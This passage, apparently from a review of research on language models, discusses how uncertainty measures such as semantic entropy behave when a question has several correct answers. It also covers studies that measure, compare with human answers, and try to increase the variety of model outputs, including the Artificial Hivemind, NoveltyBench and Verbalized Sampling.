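Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested that case and reported performance close to random. They use "ambiguity" to mean that a question has several correct answers, not that it is unclear. They split the uncertainty into the same two parts as the next-token loss. The entropy of the true probabilities, $p^*$, measures the variety in the correct answers (aleatoric uncertainty). The KL divergence from $p^*$ to the model's probabilities, $p$, measures the model's error (epistemic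 uncertainty).

If only one answer is right, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the model's error is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy in the model's answers then guarantees a large error, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy means the model is confidently right or confidently wrong, and a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong.

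When a question has several right answers, neither conclusion holds. Suppose a model names the Pont Neuf 60% of the time and the Pont des Arts 40%. If the true split is also 60/40, the model's error is zero. If only the Pont des Arts is right, its error is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92 nats. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on them can distinguish the two. This is again a problem of non-identifiability, and drawing more samples wouldn't help.

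To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated $p^*$ from how often each correct answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then measured how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, it scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.59 on questions adapted from MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on questions adapted from AmbigQA. Disagreement among three different models did no better, scoring at least 0.85 on TriviaQA but about 0.50 on the MAQA questions.

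These figures measure something stricter than whether an answer is right. A model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong, but its error is huge by this definition because it never answers "heat" or "fuel", which wouldn't matter to someone who needs just one correct component. The matched triplets test whether the given answer is acceptable, which is more practical. Semantic entropy's performance fell less on that test, from an average of 0.79 over the five models with one answer to 0.72 with several, on the same kind of scale. So it can still help to find wrong answers when several are right, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's answers match the proportions in Wikipedia.

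### Adding a label for ambiguity

If uncertainty means different things for different questions, a system could first estimate which kind of question it has. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. A third model estimates the probability $a$ that a question is ambiguous, and the system combines the two predictions:

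$$\text{predicted error} = (1-a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

A second version of the system keeps a single predictor and adjusts its output according to $a$. For Qwen3-14B, the first version raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, and the second raised it from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA. As before, random withholding scores 0 and perfect withholding scores 1. For example, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, and a predictor that used semantic entropy alone put the chance of error at 73.8%. The adjusted prediction was close to zero.

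The gains may not come mainly from detecting ambiguity. If they did, replacing the estimated probability of ambiguity with the true label should help, but it usually made the results worse. With the true labels, semantic entropy reached only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. For another measure, the estimated probabilities raised the TriviaQA score from 0.204 to 0.568, while the true labels left it at about 0.20. The model that estimates ambiguity seems to pick up other signs that an answer is wrong. The improvement was also much smaller when the predictor already had all six measures of uncertainty; on AmbigQA, the first version's score rose from 0.555 to 0.571. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings for these two datasets using the same questions on which they report results, so even these figures may be somewhat high.

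Their scoring accepts any stored answer, so the system learns whether an answer is defensible under some reading. That works for "Name a bridge in Paris". For "How long is the bridge?", it could make a system more confident in the length of a bridge the user didn't mean. In that case, a label marking the question as ambiguous would be more useful for prompting the system to ask which bridge the user means.

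### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing, whether they are right or wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. Models can learn a mistake as firmly as a fact and then repeat the mistake in every sample.

They tried to separate these cases using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores and discards their overall size, which may indicate how familiar the subject is to the model. When every sample agrees, semantic entropy is always zero, so on those questions it scored exactly 0.5, or chance, at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The logit-based measure scored 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than chance but too low to rely on.

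*The DECK Taxonomy* sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives their tokens a high probability, and reports that a different combination of methods detects each of the four types. Neither test flags a wrong answer that is both repeated and highly probable, so detecting it requires another source of information, such as a search or a reference answer.

Agreement is still useful evidence when a question is clear and has one answer, especially if the model is usually right about similar questions. It is weaker evidence if the sample is small, since ten replies can easily miss a less common answer. If every reply to "Name a bridge in Paris" is the Pont Neuf, the Pont des Arts is still a correct answer. And if the question is "How long is the bridge?", even a thousand replies that all correctly give the length of the Pont Neuf can't show that the user meant that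 bridge.

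## Whether models use the range of acceptable answers

Even when all of a model's replies are acceptable, sampling it repeatedly shows how much of the range of acceptable answers people are likely to see. For example, a model that always names the Pont Neuf when asked for a bridge in Paris is always correct, but if thirty pupils each ask it for one to write about, they will all get the same bridge.

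### Counting valid answers

Kirsten and colleagues use "epistemic diversity" to mean the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. They asked ten models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist, and checked the people named against Wikipedia's lists for each profession. In ten samples, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people on average. Together, the models covered only 2% to 24% of the lists, depending on the profession. These percentages understate how much of the acceptable range the models covered, because few readers would call everyone on such a list well known.

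Kirsten and colleagues also compared the strategies that models use in mathematical proofs. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten samples the models produced only Euclid's.

Models can often produce acceptable answers that they don't give in response to ordinary requests. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which ordinary requests bring out, from latent diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for a new answer and rules out the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was only 1% of latent diversity. Over ten responses, asking for alternatives in follow-up messages worked about as well as ruling out earlier answers, while raising the temperature had little effect. When pressed for more answers, some models began to give invalid names, and for Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid.

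### Infinity-Chat

Most creative requests have no list of valid answers to check against, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar a model's answers are to one another. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests, by having GPT-4o sort 37,426 short requests from WildChat. About 58% of the open-ended requests ask for creative content. The researchers rewrote ambiguous requests to make them clear, so the collection is mainly useful for studying how much outputs vary.

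For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 samples from each model at temperature 1 and converted every answer into an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

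The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). Its best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, answers from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

### How similar are two different ideas?

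Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity threshold of 0.8 means little without a suitable baseline. The original paper's baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format.

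A stricter baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among the original answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared. They identified the ideas by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the text. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Similarity exceeded 0.8 for 20% of the pairs identified by labels and 32% of those identified by clusters.

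Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains under this baseline. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% may be the share of requests whose average similarity exceeded 0.8, as the 79% is, rather than the share of individual pairs. The comparison also shows only that models often repeat an idea, which people answering the same request might do too.

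The finding of two clusters held up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers with metaphors about time from 15 models and labelled what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. In the original answers, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's only 3.3%. This correction doesn't make the models look more inventive, because many of the rarer images came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

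An October 2026 revision of the original paper is more careful on these points. Jiang and colleagues now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", but still mention two "primary visual clusters". They say the unrelated pairs are only a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

### Comparisons with people

Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers, so their data can't show whether models vary less than people do. People might also often compare time to a river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors. Two other studies include human answers, but to different requests.

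*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) sampled 23 open models 50 times on each of 390 prompts, which covered 13 languages and which volunteers had already answered. It used the same embedding model as Jiang and Schaeffer.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
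| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, one model resampled | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The requests differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within a study are safe. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, where the gap is 0.09. Davey and colleagues also defend comparing several people with one model, because people normally hear from many others but may all consult the same model. This comparison gives a larger gap, which appeared in every language, with two other embedding models, and with a measure that counts only shared four-character sequences. The gap also remained when they cut every text to 500 characters, an important check because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'.

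Each prompt had only about three human answers. People also differ in style and effort as well as in ideas, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the models' similar tone. In Basque, answers from different models were less alike than answers from different people. Within a language, models that translated into it better tended to give less varied answers.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted answers that differ in a way that matters to the user, rather than using embeddings. They defined two answers as functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one would gain little from the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100,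 although an appendix gives 71%.

The benchmark has 1,000 requests from WildChat and 100 that the researchers wrote. In ten samples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Smaller models often gave more. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.66, compared with 3.03 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 requests. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, they named seven different people. Of the five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper, four name Maryam Mirzakhani. The researchers consider the variety in their own answers a low estimate for people in general, since they all work or study at one institution. But they may also have tried harder than most people to be original, because they were building a test of variety.

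### Why models repeat themselves, and what helps

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of models' answers to the raters whose choices guide preference training. They find that raters favour typical text, a preference that training can magnify. This fits older work in psychology showing that people tend to like and believe what is familiar and easy to read.

Their own data suggest that fine-tuning on example replies reduces variety more than preference training does. They measured the variety of poems (one minus the average similarity) from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training. Variety was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came during fine-tuning, which doesn't involve comparing replies. Some of that loss may be harmless, if the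 pretrained model's poems varied partly because it followed the request less closely.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompt that asks for several replies at once, each with a probability. They reason that the likeliest reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, whereas the likeliest reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes like the one in the pretraining text. In creative writing, this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. It kept Tulu's variety at about 30% through the later stages. The researchers also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

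| Task | One reply per request | Several replies | Several, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities seems to help with poems and stories, but for jokes nearly all the gain comes from asking for several jokes. Probabilities may also add little for factual lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions. The model's coverage was 92.8% when the prompt asked only for all the answers and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities.

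Showing a model its earlier answers also increases variety. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers when they could see their previous answers and were asked for a different one each time. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original increased variety much less.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a more favourable result from rewording, but mostly on measures based on embeddings. One of their five phrasings, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", spread the answers over 120 effective dimensions of the embedding space, up from 44. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the share the model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors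 were any good.

These results bear on who should fix the problem. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about prompts, and that human ratings never showed that min-p increases variety. The October 2026 revision calls methods applied at the time of use "an important part of the solution", but argues that relying on them alone burdens users. A company can reduce that burden by adding instructions that users don't see. Training can also help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to a target, whether it starts too low or too high.

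### Scoring answers when tastes differ

Reward models and LLM judges often have to score several acceptable answers to one request. To test how well they do this, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 of the requests. People rated 750 single answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs, with 25 people judging each item. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges. The automatic scores tracked the human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed strongly.

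Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any imperfect score is worse at ranking answers that are nearly equal. Splitting the 25 raters into two groups and checking how well each group's ratings predict the other's on the same items would show how much of the drop is specific to the models. The drop still matters in practice because a reward model has to score these answers, and training acts on small differences in score. An average also hides disagreement among raters, which response sets would record.

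### When variety is worth having

Someone who asks once and reads one reply gains nothing from variety between samples. *NoveltyBench* includes this in its second score, which assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$. For ten answers, the score is

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^9 n_{10} u_{10}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^9}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ out of 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With $p = 0.8$, a model that gives one perfect answer ten times scores 2.24. If its second answer were new and equally good, it would score 4.03. With $p = 0$, only the first answer counts. Varied but poor answers also score low. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most different answers of any model, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was 2.81, compared with 4.63 for the small Gemma 2.

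The right value of $p$ depends on the request. A request to roll an imaginary die calls for a different number each time. A person asked for the best car to buy would probably name the same one every day, and a model that changed its recommendation daily would seem unreliable. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* similarly finds that narrow output can be useful in programming, where models more often write efficient code, but harmful when it leaves out differing opinions.

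The case for variety is stronger across a population than for one user. If millions of people ask for a car recommendation and all get the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, no single reply is wrong, but other good cars get less attention. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often best and that a user's circumstances can properly narrow the choice. They worry more about repeated exposure to the same answer, and about students who would learn from a second proof. But varying the answer between samples would not help with "How long is the bridge?", because each user would get the length of a bridge picked at random.

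### What a sound measure would need

A measure of variety should match people's judgments of which answers are really different. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had people judge which of two models showed the wider range of ideas on 50 practical problems. Semantic entropy matched their judgments best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on wording. Semantic entropy is therefore a better starting point than embeddings alone, but 0.56 is only moderate agreement, and the measures might rank differently on other kinds of request.

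A measure of variety should also exclude answers that fail. In Davey and colleagues' study, the smallest Gemma 3 models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they wrote incoherent text. Average similarity can mislead even when every answer is sound. If most metaphors in a set use a river and a few are completely different, the set can have the same average similarity as a set of mild rephrasings, so evaluators should also report how common each idea is.

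Finally, the measure requires human answers to the same requests, with enough people per request and texts of similar length. Such answers are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot with paid participants because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They suggest comparing how often models give their most common idea with how often people give it. For metaphors about time, 80.5% of the models' answers use a river, but they don't know the share among people.
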